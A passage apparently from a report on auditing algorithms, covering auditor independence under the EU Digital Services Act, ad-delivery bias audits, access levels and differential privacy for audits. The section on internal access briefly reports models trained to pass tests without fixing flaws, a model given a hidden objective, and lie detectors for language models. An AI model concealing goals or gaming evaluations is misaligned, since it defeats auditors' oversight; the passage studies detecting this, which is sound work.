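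The three writers work for KPMG and read the trend as a measurable improvement in compliance. They may be right, but auditors who had become more lenient would produce the same figures. Article 37 has no equivalent of the Gujarat back-checks that would show which explanation is correct.

The quality of the auditors' work also varies. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One rule forbids platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated how the platform separated minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figures. Meta's auditors accepted the age users had stated as "reasonable certainty".

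Another rule gives users control over how a platform recommends content. For YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings. For Facebook and Instagram, it checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach. KPMG gave TikTok a negative conclusion, reporting that it could not get enough evidence to tell whether the settings had worked throughout the year. Other platforms passed even though their auditors had weaker evidence.

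Solarova and colleagues had only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential annexes may contain better tests. They also can't show that payment caused the weaknesses. TikTok paid KPMG just as Google and Meta paid EY, yet KPMG was more candid. Much of the problem probably comes from the auditors' methods, which come from financial auditing. Those methods suit controls that stay the same until someone changes them, whereas a recommender system keeps learning.

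Terzis and colleagues wrote their critique before any of these reports appeared, and its strongest points concern influence that a platform can have without threatening anyone:

- The platform drafts the benchmarks against which the auditor will judge it. If the auditor thinks a benchmark is poor, the usual outcome is a "positive with comments" conclusion, not a negative one. Platforms may also come to prefer auditors with easy benchmarks.
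- A compliance officer at the platform organises and supervises the audit.
- The main auditor can hire subcontractors for difficult subjects such as algorithms or fundamental rights. They will want more work from the same firm, which could bury a critical finding.
- Under Article 37(5), an auditor may leave out anything it could not audit, provided it explains why. Terzis and colleagues expect auditors to use this clause to avoid the hardest questions about a platform's effects on society.

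The way Meta's auditors handled "reasonable certainty" illustrates the danger in the first point. If a platform can get a convenient definition accepted, it has little reason to pressure anyone about the verdict.

The rules do require the auditor to attach its contract with the platform, and any other relevant agreements between them, to the final report. This requirement is worth copying because it lets readers look for the kinds of gap that the pymetrics contract had. Terzis and colleagues would go further and have auditors list every document they requested and did not get.

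### A body to oversee the auditors

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) propose an oversight body for AI auditors. Congress created a similar body for American accountants through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after a series of accounting scandals. This non-profit corporation decides who may audit public companies, and it investigates and fines auditors.

An AI auditor has no comparable licence to lose. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) lists possible safeguards drawn from work by Raji and colleagues and others. The list includes a ban on selling other services to audited companies, legal liability for false assurances, common criteria, professional training and government selection of auditors. Lam and colleagues, who do audits for a living, accept that a company may pay its own auditor if the safeguards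 are rigorous.

The history of the American body suggests that oversight alone may not take power away from companies, which still choose and pay their accountants. Three former heads of the US financial regulator supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. Gujarat's regulator could also take away licences, but the threat had little effect while nobody checked the readings. An oversight body for AI audits would need the money and the access to repeat some of the tests itself.

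The licensing body would also have to decide whom to license. If only licensed auditors could get special access, it would shut out many of the academics and journalists who developed algorithm auditing. A licence could instead be compulsory only for audits that the law requires.

### Grading independence

An auditor under no financial pressure can still miss what the company missed if both rely on the same tools or the same doubtful records. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore add two scales to the one they use for who controls the auditor. They designed all three for audits of AI agents, where the auditor may also use AI.

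| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology the two sides share | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people or system under review | The same AI model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | The same management | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | Logs that the provider could alter |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | At most a cloud service | Signed records that reveal later changes |
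| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays | No AI component | Records from protected hardware that proves which program made them |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades on the three scales. If a regulator appoints an auditor who runs the company's AI model on the system's own account of its behaviour, the grades are 3, 0 and 0, and the audit gets 0. An auditor who cannot find out which technology the company uses gets at most 1 on the second scale.

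The scales fit a conventional audit less well, but they can still show where it is weak. The pymetrics auditors would score 2 for control but at most 1 for evidence, because the company supplied all the code and data and could have altered them unnoticed.

The case for the technology scale is that a second checker catches more of what the first missed when their errors are independent. Suppose a system contains 1,000 faults and two checkers each miss 10% of them. If their errors are independent, the second checker misses 10% of the 100 faults that the first missed, so only 10 faults, or 1%, escape both. If they have exactly the same blind spots, the second checker catches none of those 100 faults, and 10% escape both.

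Most pairs of checkers fall somewhere in between. If each misses a share *p* of the faults, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), the share that escapes both is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.1 and *ρ* at 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.045, so 5.5% of the faults escape.

Buying from different vendors may not lower the correlation much. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which 4.9% of the faults would escape both checkers. The judges were rating text, not auditing, so the figure is only a rough guide. People who share no technology can also make the same mistakes. In an earlier experiment, 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together much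 more often than chance would predict. Two accounting firms with the same training and methods could easily miss the same faults.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also built a model to compare whole audits. In its worst case, an outside firm that uses the company's own family of AI models finds and reports only 8.9% of the faults the company missed, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team with separate technology and protected records finds and reports 51.6%. The two audits' overall grades, 0 and 1, put them in the right order but don't show how large the gap is, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three grades.

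Those results depend on Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumption that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds and an outside firm paid by the company reports 90%. They did not measure these rates. Outside firms disclosed much less in the ordinary audits in Gujarat. About 44% of readings there were really over the limit, but auditors reported only about 15% as over it, so they disclosed at most about 35% of the violations. By the same calculation, auditors under the new rules disclosed up to about 86%.

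Gujarat may be an extreme case, and many of its auditors probably never took the measurements, but it shows how much the model's assumption about disclosure matters. With separate technology and protected records, the model's company-paid outside firm reports 77% of the missed faults in the worst case. That rises to 86% if a third party appoints and pays the auditor. If the company-paid firm disclosed only 35% of what it found, it would report 30% of the missed faults, and having a third party appoint and pay the auditor would nearly triple that share.

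## Deciding how much access the audit needs

After settling who chooses and pays the auditor, the two sides have to decide what the auditor may see. A sensible way is to list the questions the audit must answer and find the lowest level of access needed to answer each one. Asking for more creates risks for no benefit and gives the company good reasons to refuse.

| Level of access | What the auditor sees | A question it can answer |
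|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What any user or customer can see | Do more men than women see this job ad? |
| Richer statistics | Totals that the company calculates, such as ad deliveries by gender | How large is the gap, and is it growing? |
| Data samples | Records of individual people, with the system's decision on each | Does the system make more mistakes about one group than another? |
| Code and model | The program, and sometimes the calculations behind each answer | What causes the gap, and could unusual inputs trigger behaviour that ordinary tests miss? |
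| Internal documents and staff | Design choices, the company's own test results, and people who can explain them | Would the company's safeguards catch the problem next time? |

Computer scientists use "white-box access" to mean full access to a model's inner workings. "Grey-box access" is a partial view, such as the probabilities behind an answer. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) added the term "outside-the-box" for information about how a company built and uses a system.

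An auditor with a higher level of access does not automatically have the lower levels. The pymetrics auditors read the code but never saw how real applicants had fared, so they could not have found the positions that later turned out to fail the four-fifths rule.

### Paired job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn

The 2021 audit by Imana and colleagues shows how much outsiders can learn from the public interface. US law lets employers prefer qualified people, so a platform could argue that more men saw an ad because more men were qualified for the job. To test that defence, the researchers ran two ads at the same time, to the same audience, for jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differed by gender. Rival bids and the mix of people online would affect both ads equally, so if the algorithm ignored gender, the ads should reach about the same share of women.

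| Job | Employer or industry with more men | Employer or industry with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers were men) | Instacart (more than half of drivers were women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all employees were women) | Netflix (35% of technical employees were women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women held 17.9% of such jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women held 62% of such jobs at jewellers) |

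The researchers ran each pair three times on each platform, with a different audience each time and a budget of $50 per ad. In all nine Facebook trials, the two ads reached significantly different shares of women, in line with the gender makeup of the existing workforces.

The researchers had set these ads to reach people likely to apply. They then repeated the Facebook trials with the goal of reaching as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but for each job at least two of the three trials still showed a significant difference, so the advertiser's choice of goal could explain only part of the skew.

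On LinkedIn, only one of nine trials showed a significant difference, and only just. The researchers give contradictory accounts of its direction. With nine tests at the 5% level, there is a 37% chance that at least one will look significant by luck, so this result is weak evidence of a real difference.

LinkedIn didn't break down an ad's viewers by gender, so the researchers inferred gender from its figures on viewers' counties. They uploaded names from North Carolina's public voter records, using only men from half the counties and only women from the other half. LinkedIn matched about 12% of the names to accounts. The researchers then counted each viewer in a "male" county as a man. This worked, but LinkedIn hid any county with fewer than three viewers, which left the gender of 31% to 44% of viewers unknown in the trials the researchers tabulated.

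This audit cost close to $5,000, while an earlier audit of political ads on Facebook cost up to $13,000. Global Witness, whose tests led to the Dutch ruling against Meta, found similar stereotypes in five other countries, according to Dotto.

The researchers could not see users' profiles, so they could not test directly whether equally qualified men and women had the same chance of seeing an ad. They could show that Facebook's algorithm caused the skew, but not which of its data or predictions were responsible.

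### How many people the auditor needs

An auditor can calculate in advance how large a sample a comparison needs. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of women among the viewers of two ads, the number of viewers needed for each ad is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent gap to 5%. The 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, known as 80% statistical power.

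Suppose women make up 50% of one ad's viewers and 40% of the other's. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 385 viewers per ad. The auditor needs about 1,560 viewers per ad to tell 50% from 45%, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed.

In one LinkedIn trial, the researchers could infer the gender of 474 viewers of the Domino's ad and 426 viewers of the Instacart ad. Women made up 49% of the first group and 54% of the second. Bias would produce a gap in this direction, but the samples were less than a third of the size needed to detect a five-point gap reliably. With samples this small, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about nine points. LinkedIn may well have delivered the ads fairly, but any single trial could easily have missed a gap of five points.

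A small amount of special access would have helped this audit considerably. If LinkedIn had reported the gender of every viewer, the two samples would have grown to 806 and 757 at no extra cost, enough to detect a gap of about seven points. At the prices the researchers paid, reaching 1,560 viewers of known gender would have cost roughly $100 per ad with that reporting, compared with $170 without it.

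The formula also assumes that every viewer is a different person. Platforms usually count impressions, and one person can account for several. Only the platform knows how often this happens, so an auditor should ask for the number of distinct people in each group.

The smallest group determines how large a data sample to ask for. If a group makes up 5% of a hiring tool's applicants, a random sample needs about 7,700 records to include 385 of its members.

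### Fake teenagers on TikTok

Outsiders can also test what a platform shows to particular kinds of users. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) used fake accounts to test whether TikTok complied with the Digital Services Act's ban on profiling minors for ads. The platforms' official auditors had only weakly tested compliance with this ban.

They created pairs of automated accounts, each with a "minor" aged 16 or 17 and an "adult" aged 20 or 21. The two accounts in a pair had the same gender and the same interest, which was beauty, fitness or gaming. For one day, the accounts searched for videos on their topic, watched them to the end and liked them. Then, over ten days in December 2025, each account spent an hour a day on TikTok's main feed through a German internet connection. The accounts kept liking videos on their topic and skipped the rest.

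The accounts received 7,095 videos, and an AI model classified 1,346 of them as advertising. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model's category about 90% of the time. The researchers dropped a fourth pair of accounts, interested in politics, because the model had trouble with satire and other material in those feeds.

| Kind of advertising | Shown to the three minors | Shown to the three adults |
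|---|---|---|
| Ads that advertisers paid TikTok to show | 28, of which 4 (14%) matched the account's interest | 515, of which 109 (21%) matched |
| Other commercial videos, such as influencers' promotions | 237, of which 217 (92%) matched | 566, of which 450 (80%) matched |

Some videos would match an account's interests even without profiling, so the researchers compared each account with others of the same age but different interests. For the minor interested in beauty, 92% of the commercial videos outside TikTok's ad system were about beauty. For the other two minors, the figure was under 6%.

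Solarova and colleagues concluded that TikTok complied with the letter of the law, because the Act counts content as an ad only if the platform receives money to promote it. Minors still received heavily targeted advertising from influencers and brands, most of it unlabeled.

The finding about influencers is strong because the differences are so large, but the finding that TikTok did not profile minors for paid ads is weaker. It rests on 28 ads, 21 of which went to one account, and the minor interested in fitness received none. Ads shown to the same account are also not independent, so the usual statistical tests overstate how certain the results are.

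The fake minors all gave a minor's birth date, so the audit cannot show whether TikTok recognises real teenagers who lie about their age. To test that, an auditor needs the platform's records of how it estimates age and a way to check those estimates against users' real ages.

### What the company's data adds, and how it can mislead

Totals supplied by an organisation can be enough to provide evidence of discrimination. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined an algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The Institute had no access to individual records or the model and only compared totals of right and wrong decisions for different groups. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) reports that this analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

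But an auditor who gets only totals has to trust that the company added them up correctly and chose the right things to count. In 2022, Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discriminatory housing ads. It agreed to adjust its bids in ad auctions so that each ad's audience would better match the people eligible to see it, and later extended the system to job ads. A reviewer whom Meta proposes and pays checks the results for housing ads every four months. The reviewer recalculates the scores from totals that Meta supplies, but runs no test ads and receives no information about costs.

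Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, bought pairs of identical ads, one with Meta's mitigation system and one without. The system reduced imbalances, but the ads reached fewer people for the same money. The official reviewer could not have learned this from its data. The settlement also counts impressions, so Meta could improve its score by showing an ad to the same women several times. A cooperative audit that relies on a company's statistics should set aside some money for outside tests like these.

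Records of individual people give an auditor more freedom, provided the records are good enough. To find out how good they must be, Zaccour and colleagues trained models on two public datasets. One model predicted whether people on parole in the state of Georgia would reoffend, and the other predicted whether low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. The researchers measured the gap between racial groups with the full audit data, then repeated the measurement with worse data and counted how many estimates still fell within the original margin of error.

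| What the auditor received | Estimates within the original margin |
|---|---|
| A random 30% of the records | 68% |
| All records, but with 1% of the most important values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% |
| Synthetic records, which a program generates to imitate real ones | Under 10%, and under 1% where the true gap was large |

Totals with random noise added for privacy did much better, unless the sample was small or the noise extreme.

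An estimate outside the margin does not always lead to a wrong conclusion. With complete data and at least 1,000 records, auditors would seldom have misjudged whether a gap existed. But when the true gap was seven percentage points, a quarter of the samples of 500 people would have led them to identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. The risk may be a little lower for an auditor of one finished model, because the researchers retrained the model on each of 100 random splits of the data, which added variation.

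Missing inputs are harder to spot than small samples. If a company removes an important column from its records to protect privacy, and the auditor runs the remaining data through the model, the auditor will probably underestimate a large gap between groups and have no way of knowing it. Auditors should get a full list of the model's inputs. They should also ask how many values are missing in each group, because Black players at pymetrics had more missing values than other players.

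The results for synthetic data are the most worrying, because companies can present it as a generous way to protect privacy. One popular generator made every model look fair, however biased the model was. An auditor should refuse synthetic data for measuring discrimination, though it may be useful for practising with the file format.

A company may also hand over records without the model's decisions. An auditor who knows how the company built the model can train a copy, but asking for the decisions is much easier. In the parole example, using a copy took about 160% more data to give similarly reliable results.

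### When the auditor has to look inside

In early 2024, outside auditors of the most advanced AI models usually had only black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough. Because nobody can test every input, auditors can miss failures that only rare inputs trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

With access to the model's internals, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model further on a few examples to see whether dangerous abilities the developer tried to remove come back.

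Casper and colleagues gave the example of a chatbot that flatters users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who can only ask the chatbot questions can collect examples of flattery but can't prove that it never happens. If the model's internal calculations contained no information about a user's political views, that would be much stronger evidence that it does not adapt its answers to those views.

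An algorithm auditor replied a month later in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She argues that an audit should establish whether a system harms people, and that engineers should find the cause. An auditor who could also be paid to fix problems would have a reason to find them.

This is persuasive for hiring tools and job ads, where the harm appears in the results. But her own audits use all the historical data she can get from companies or regulators, so they depend on special access even though she never looks inside the model. Historical data also cannot reveal a harm that has not happened yet. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot could help someone build a weapon has to test for that ability.

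Later work mostly treats black-box access as a starting point. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum for a useful audit because it provides evidence about the actual system, but leaves open when auditors need more. Access improved slowly. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders often still had only black-box access in January 2026, at the developer's discretion. A few AI companies have since let assessors work inside the company. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that anyone can inspect the internals of models that companies publish in full, such as DeepSeek's, without permission.

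Evidence since 2024 supports Casper and colleagues on some questions but not others. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with access to the model and its training data discovered the objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. In another comparison they cite, lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that used its text.

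Their own simulated audits, from November 2026, put numbers on how far an auditor can replace access with more data or computing power:

- **Measuring a gap between groups:** with enough computing power, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.
- **Catching a developer who swaps answers:** on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detectors that saw only the yes-or-no answers stayed at 0.5 however much data they had. With full access to the internals, the average rose to about 0.69.
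- **Detecting lies by large language models:** a detector trained on 3,000 replies without access to the internals scored 0.90 on the same scale. One trained on only 100 replies, but with a view of one internal layer, scored 0.92. With both 3,000 replies and one layer, the score was 0.98, and further layers added almost nothing.

A company that refuses to open its language model could therefore give the auditor 30 times as much data instead, and the resulting lie detector would work nearly as well. No amount of extra data would help an auditor who suspects swapped answers and sees only yes or no. These estimates of how much data can replace access are too rough to set a contract's terms, especially since the lie-detection results come from a single benchmark.

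Auditors also need to know what to look for, however much access they have. The best-equipped lie detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. More training data sometimes made them worse at recognising new kinds of lie, probably because they had become too specialised.

When an auditor needs the model itself, the company can still keep it from leaking. Casper and colleagues suggest running the auditor's programs on the company's servers without letting anyone copy the model, or giving auditors a secure room on the premises. Both protect secrets better than sending files, but they may let the company watch the tests, which is a good reason to start with questions that need less access.

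A contract can set the order of access in advance. The auditor might start with an outside test and statistics by group, then gain a right to individual records if the gap between groups exceeds an agreed size, and to the code and staff if the records do not explain the gap. The company then knows beforehand what access it must give after a bad result, and the auditor does not have to renegotiate when the company has the most to hide.

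## Letting auditors measure bias without exposing users

Companies often give auditors statistics about groups of users before any other special access, but even these can expose individuals. Suppose a platform predicts that 412 people in a group would respond to an ad for disability insurance. If the number rises to 413 when Anna joins, the auditor learns something about her health.

A company can avoid exposing users by adding random noise to the answers it gives auditors or by releasing artificial records instead of real ones. It can also let auditors use the real data, but only in a place it controls.

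### Asking a platform for its predictions

Before a platform shows someone an ad or a post, it calculates a relevance score, which is its prediction of how likely that person is to respond. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, proposed that platforms let auditors query these scores through an interface closed to ordinary users and advertisers. They call this platform-supported auditing. For a job ad, it would work in four steps:

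1. **The auditor uploads the ad and a list of users.** The auditor already knows each person's gender and whether they are qualified for the job, usually because they volunteered the information. Men and women go in separate lists. Volunteers can give their exact account names, which avoids the poor matching of names to accounts in the 2021 job ad audit.
2. **The platform scores everyone on the lists.** It holds passing circumstances constant, such as the time of day and how long someone has been logged in.
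3. **The platform returns noisy counts.** It counts how many people in each group received each score, adds random noise to every count and sends the auditor the results.
4. **The auditor tests for bias.** The auditor picks a measure of fairness that suits the question. For job ads, the researchers chose equality of opportunity, which here means that qualified people in every group have the same chance of receiving each score.

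The platform does not have to reveal anyone's score, its code, its model, or the model's training data or inputs.

No ad runs, so rival advertisers and the mix of people online cannot distort the result, and the auditor pays nothing for advertising. The same interface could test how a platform ranks news or political posts. But the audit cannot show who would see the ad. Men and women with equal scores could still see it at different rates if rivals bid more for women's attention. To measure that outcome, an auditor still has to buy some ads.

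### How noise hides one person

The third step relies on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that results barely depend on any one person's data. Take two datasets, *D*₁ and *D*₂, that are identical except that one of them includes an extra person. A program *M* that produces noisy answers is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible answers *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*].

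A smaller *ε* (epsilon) means stronger protection. When *ε* is 0.1, one person's data can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely. The limit rises to about 2.7 times as likely when *ε* is 1, and to about 22,000 times as likely when *ε* is 10, which guarantees very little protection.

The usual way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism. The program draws a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and adds it to the true count. One person can change a count by at most one, so the distribution needs a scale of 1/*ε*, which gives it a standard deviation of √2/*ε*.

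With *ε* at 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14 people. Half the time, the noise moves the count by less than 7, but one time in 20 it moves it by more than 30. How much this matters depends on the size of the group. An auditor also faces ordinary sampling error, because the people on the list are only a sample of the platform's users. If about half of a group receives a high score, the typical errors (standard deviations) in that share are:

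| People in the group | Error from noise | Sampling error | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 points | 7 points | 29 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 5,000 | 0.3 points | 0.7 points | 0.8 points |

In the group of 50, the noise hides almost anything the auditor might look for. In groups of more than 800, it matters less than chance variation in the sample. Simulated audits by Zaccour and colleagues showed a similar pattern. Noisy totals gave reliable estimates of bias down to an *ε* of about 0.5 with 1,000 records, and down to 0.05 with more than 5,000.

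An auditor could defeat the noise by asking the same question many times, since the average of 100 answers has a typical error of only 1.4 people. The platform therefore sets a total allowance, called the privacy budget, and each answer uses part of it. If an auditor has a total *ε* of 0.1 and wants to test ten ads on the same people, each answer gets 0.01. The noise in each count grows to about 141 people, or 14 percentage points in a group of 1,000. To bring it back to 1.4 points, the auditor needs groups of 10,000. The limit also makes the interface less useful to an advertiser posing as an auditor.

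Imana and colleagues left open how to divide the budget and how often to renew it. These choices affect the auditor's independence, because a company that sets a small budget can block awkward follow-up questions without refusing any. The contract should fix the total before testing starts, and the auditor should keep part of it in reserve for surprises.

### Why minimum group sizes are not enough

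Platforms often use simpler rules, such as refusing to report on small groups. In 2021, LinkedIn gave advertisers no estimate of an audience's size if it was below 300 people. Imana and colleagues got around this in their job ad audit by combining two targeting options and subtracting the count for one of them. For example, to find how many nurses live in a small town, someone could ask for the number of nurses and teachers together, then for the number of teachers alone. If the answers are 640 and 600, there are 40 nurses. LinkedIn's estimates were only rough, but this method still revealed the approximate size of groups the rule was supposed to hide.

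Such rules can also spoil an honest audit. Because LinkedIn hid counties with very few viewers, the job ad auditors had to assume that the missing people resembled the rest. Random noise also makes results less precise, but auditors who know *ε* can calculate by how much.

Noise works best when the company adds it to the figure the auditor needs. The job ad auditors inferred gender by adding up the counts from about 50 counties for men and 50 for women. If LinkedIn had added noise to each county's count with *ε* at 0.1, each total would have had a typical error of about 100 people, in ads that reached fewer than 1,000. If it had added noise once to the total for each gender, the typical error would have been 14 people.

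Someone also has to check that the company adds the noise correctly. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) describe software tests for this in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*. The tests grew out of a plan by Facebook to let social scientists study the links its users shared. The US standards agency NIST says a lack of standards still makes differential privacy harder to use well. An auditor should at least get the value of *ε*, the size of each group and a description of how the company adds the noise.

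### What privacy costs in volunteers

Imana and colleagues calculated how many more people an auditor would need because of the noise. Their audit passes a platform if, among qualified people, no two groups differ by more than *α* in their chance of receiving any particular score. With *A* groups, *Y* possible scores and a risk *δ* of a wrong answer, each group needs at least this many qualified people:

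- without noise: (2/*α*²) × ln(2*AY*/*δ*)
- with noise: (8/*α*²) × ln(3*AY*/*δ*)

The second formula holds for any *ε* above *α*/2. The researchers' example has two groups, 100 possible scores, a largest permitted gap of 20 percentage points, and a 5% risk of error. The auditor needs 450 people per group without noise and 1,879 with it, about four times as many. The researchers prove that this ratio can never exceed 6.34.

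They consider 1,879 people realistic because earlier audits studied several thousand users and projects that recruit volunteers reached numbers of the same order. But that figure is for a permitted gap of 20 points, which is large. For a permitted gap of 5 points, the second formula gives about 30,000 people per group. Most auditors couldn't recruit that many, so the platform would probably have to supply a random sample of its users.

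The fourfold increase is also a cautious estimate, because the proof divides the permitted error equally between sampling and noise, and halving the error allowed for sampling quadruples the sample needed. The actual increase can be much smaller. In the earlier example with *ε* at 0.1, an auditor would need about 1,500 people to match the precision of 1,000 without noise.

A more serious weakness is that the test compares the groups one score at a time. Suppose the men's scores are spread evenly from 51 to 100 and the women's from 1 to 50. Each score then belongs to 2% of one group and nobody in the other, so the largest gap is two percentage points. The platform passes, even though every man outranks every woman. Imana and colleagues also describe a version, meant for continuous scores, that compares the share of each group above a given score. The gap here would then be 100 points. An auditor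 should prefer this version and ask for scores in a few broad bands, because noise accumulates when dozens of noisy counts are added together.

### Trust, and a trial on two platforms

The design protects users from a curious auditor, but it does little to protect the auditor from a dishonest platform. Imana and colleagues assume that the platform runs the same algorithm for auditors as for everyone else and reports the scores truthfully. They give four reasons to think it would:

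- Cheating in an audit required by law could bring heavy penalties, as Volkswagen discovered when it evaded emissions rules.
- Platforms want to avoid embarrassing mistakes. Facebook once gave outside researchers faulty data by accident, which undermined their studies.
- A formal process with two parties discourages abuse, as it does in financial accounting.
- Platforms have started to offer researchers data voluntarily.

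The first reason does not apply to a voluntary audit unless the contract sets its own penalties. Gujarat's environmental audits are evidence against the third reason, since they were formal and involved two parties but still missed most violations.

The researchers did not try their design on a platform. The closest real test took place in 2023, under an initiative set up by governments and technology companies after the terrorist attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, installed its tools at LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion. Four outside researchers then queried the data remotely without seeing it. Wagh, Stibler and colleagues (2025), in *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, report that LinkedIn's data covered 70 million occasions on which its algorithm had ranked items for a user's feed. LinkedIn's answers were differentially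 private.

The researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately favour sexually suggestive videos. They also found that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly, according to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*.

The trial showed that outsiders can study a platform's private records this way, but it gave the companies a lot of control. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how Dailymotion gave the researchers mock data to practise on, then reviewed their question, their code and an explanation of their method before running anything. In every deployment up to then, the company could refuse any question. The company also set the privacy budget, according to a UK government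 case study, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*.

A company that reads the auditors' code in advance knows exactly what they are testing, so the auditors lose the surprise that the pymetrics auditors tried to keep. A contract can reduce this problem by letting the company refuse questions only on privacy grounds and letting the auditors publish a list of the questions it refused.

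Evidence that the method works also comes largely from its makers. All four people who wrote the trial's technical report co-wrote Wagh and colleagues' paper, which lists them as affiliated with OpenMined.

In a later trial, the UK's AI Safety Institute wanted to question an AI model about biology without showing its questions to the model's owner, Anthropic, which did not want to hand over the model. The partners rehearsed this with public questions and GPT-2, a small public model from 2019. OpenMined put both into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that issues certificates proving which program it ran. Anthropic reviewed and approved the evaluation code without being shown the questions, and the evaluation took under two hours. Beers and Toner expect the largest models to require much more engineering.

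### Releasing protected data once

Running an interface takes effort from the platform, and somebody has to keep track of the privacy budget. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) propose that the platform instead release one set of protected records and answer no further questions.

An outside auditor testing a bank's lending model has to send it invented or borrowed applicants. If these differ from the bank's real applicants, the auditor may mismeasure the model's bias. The researchers prove that the error can be as large as the statistical distance between the two populations, which is the largest difference in the share of each that fits any one description.

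They prove it with a hypothetical model that treats men and women equally, except that among applicants with a certain trait it accepts only men. No real applicant has the trait, so in practice the model is fair. But if 10% of the auditor's invented applicants have it, the auditor will wrongly measure a gap of 10 percentage points. The proof shows only that such errors are possible.

An experiment suggests that these errors can be large. The researchers trained a model on census data from California to predict who earned more than $50,000. The true gap between men and women in its predictions was one percentage point. When the researchers measured the gap with data from other states, their estimates were off by 13 points on average. With data from any of six states, including Nebraska and Utah, an auditor would have reached the wrong conclusion about the model.

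Under P2NIA, the auditor tells the platform how many records it wants and which group it is concerned about. The platform runs its model on its own records, so the auditor no longer has to guess what the real population looks like. It then protects the records in one of two ways:

- **Scrambling:** the platform keeps each value with a probability of exp(*ε*)/(exp(*ε*) + *k* − 1), where *k* is the number of possible values, and otherwise replaces it at random. An auditor who knows *ε* can correct for this in the totals.
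- **Synthetic records:** the platform trains a program that generates artificial people with similar patterns. The researchers instruct the program to preserve the links between group, true outcome and the model's decision.

The auditor measures bias in the records it receives and never queries the model. It can analyse these records as often as it likes, because calculations on protected data don't weaken the protection.

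In tests on two sets of US census data, synthetic records gave much more accurate estimates of three fairness measures than a simulated outside audit did. But the comparison overstates P2NIA's advantage, because the simulated audit drew every characteristic at random from all possible values, which produces many implausible people. A competent auditor would at least start from census data.

The main tests also set *ε* at 10. At that level, scrambling changes a yes-or-no value about once in 22,000 times, so the auditor receives almost the real records. Stronger protection made the estimates less accurate, and on one dataset the results from synthetic records became unstable.

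These results seem to contradict Zaccour and colleagues, who found that synthetic data hid discrimination. The difference is probably that P2NIA specifies which relationships the generator should preserve. But if the group, the outcome and the decision each have two possible values, those relationships fit into a table of eight counts, from which the auditor can calculate all three fairness measures. The platform could add noise to the counts and release the table. For a planned test of bias, an auditor should ask for that table, because it is easier to produce and check than records for thousands of artificial people.

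P2NIA also depends heavily on the platform's honesty. The platform chooses the records, runs the model and produces the release on its own, so it could alter the data at any stage, and the auditor would have no other answers to check the release against. Because the platform releases data only once, the auditor cannot ask follow-up questions about a group it did not name at the start.

### Secure rooms and virtual machines

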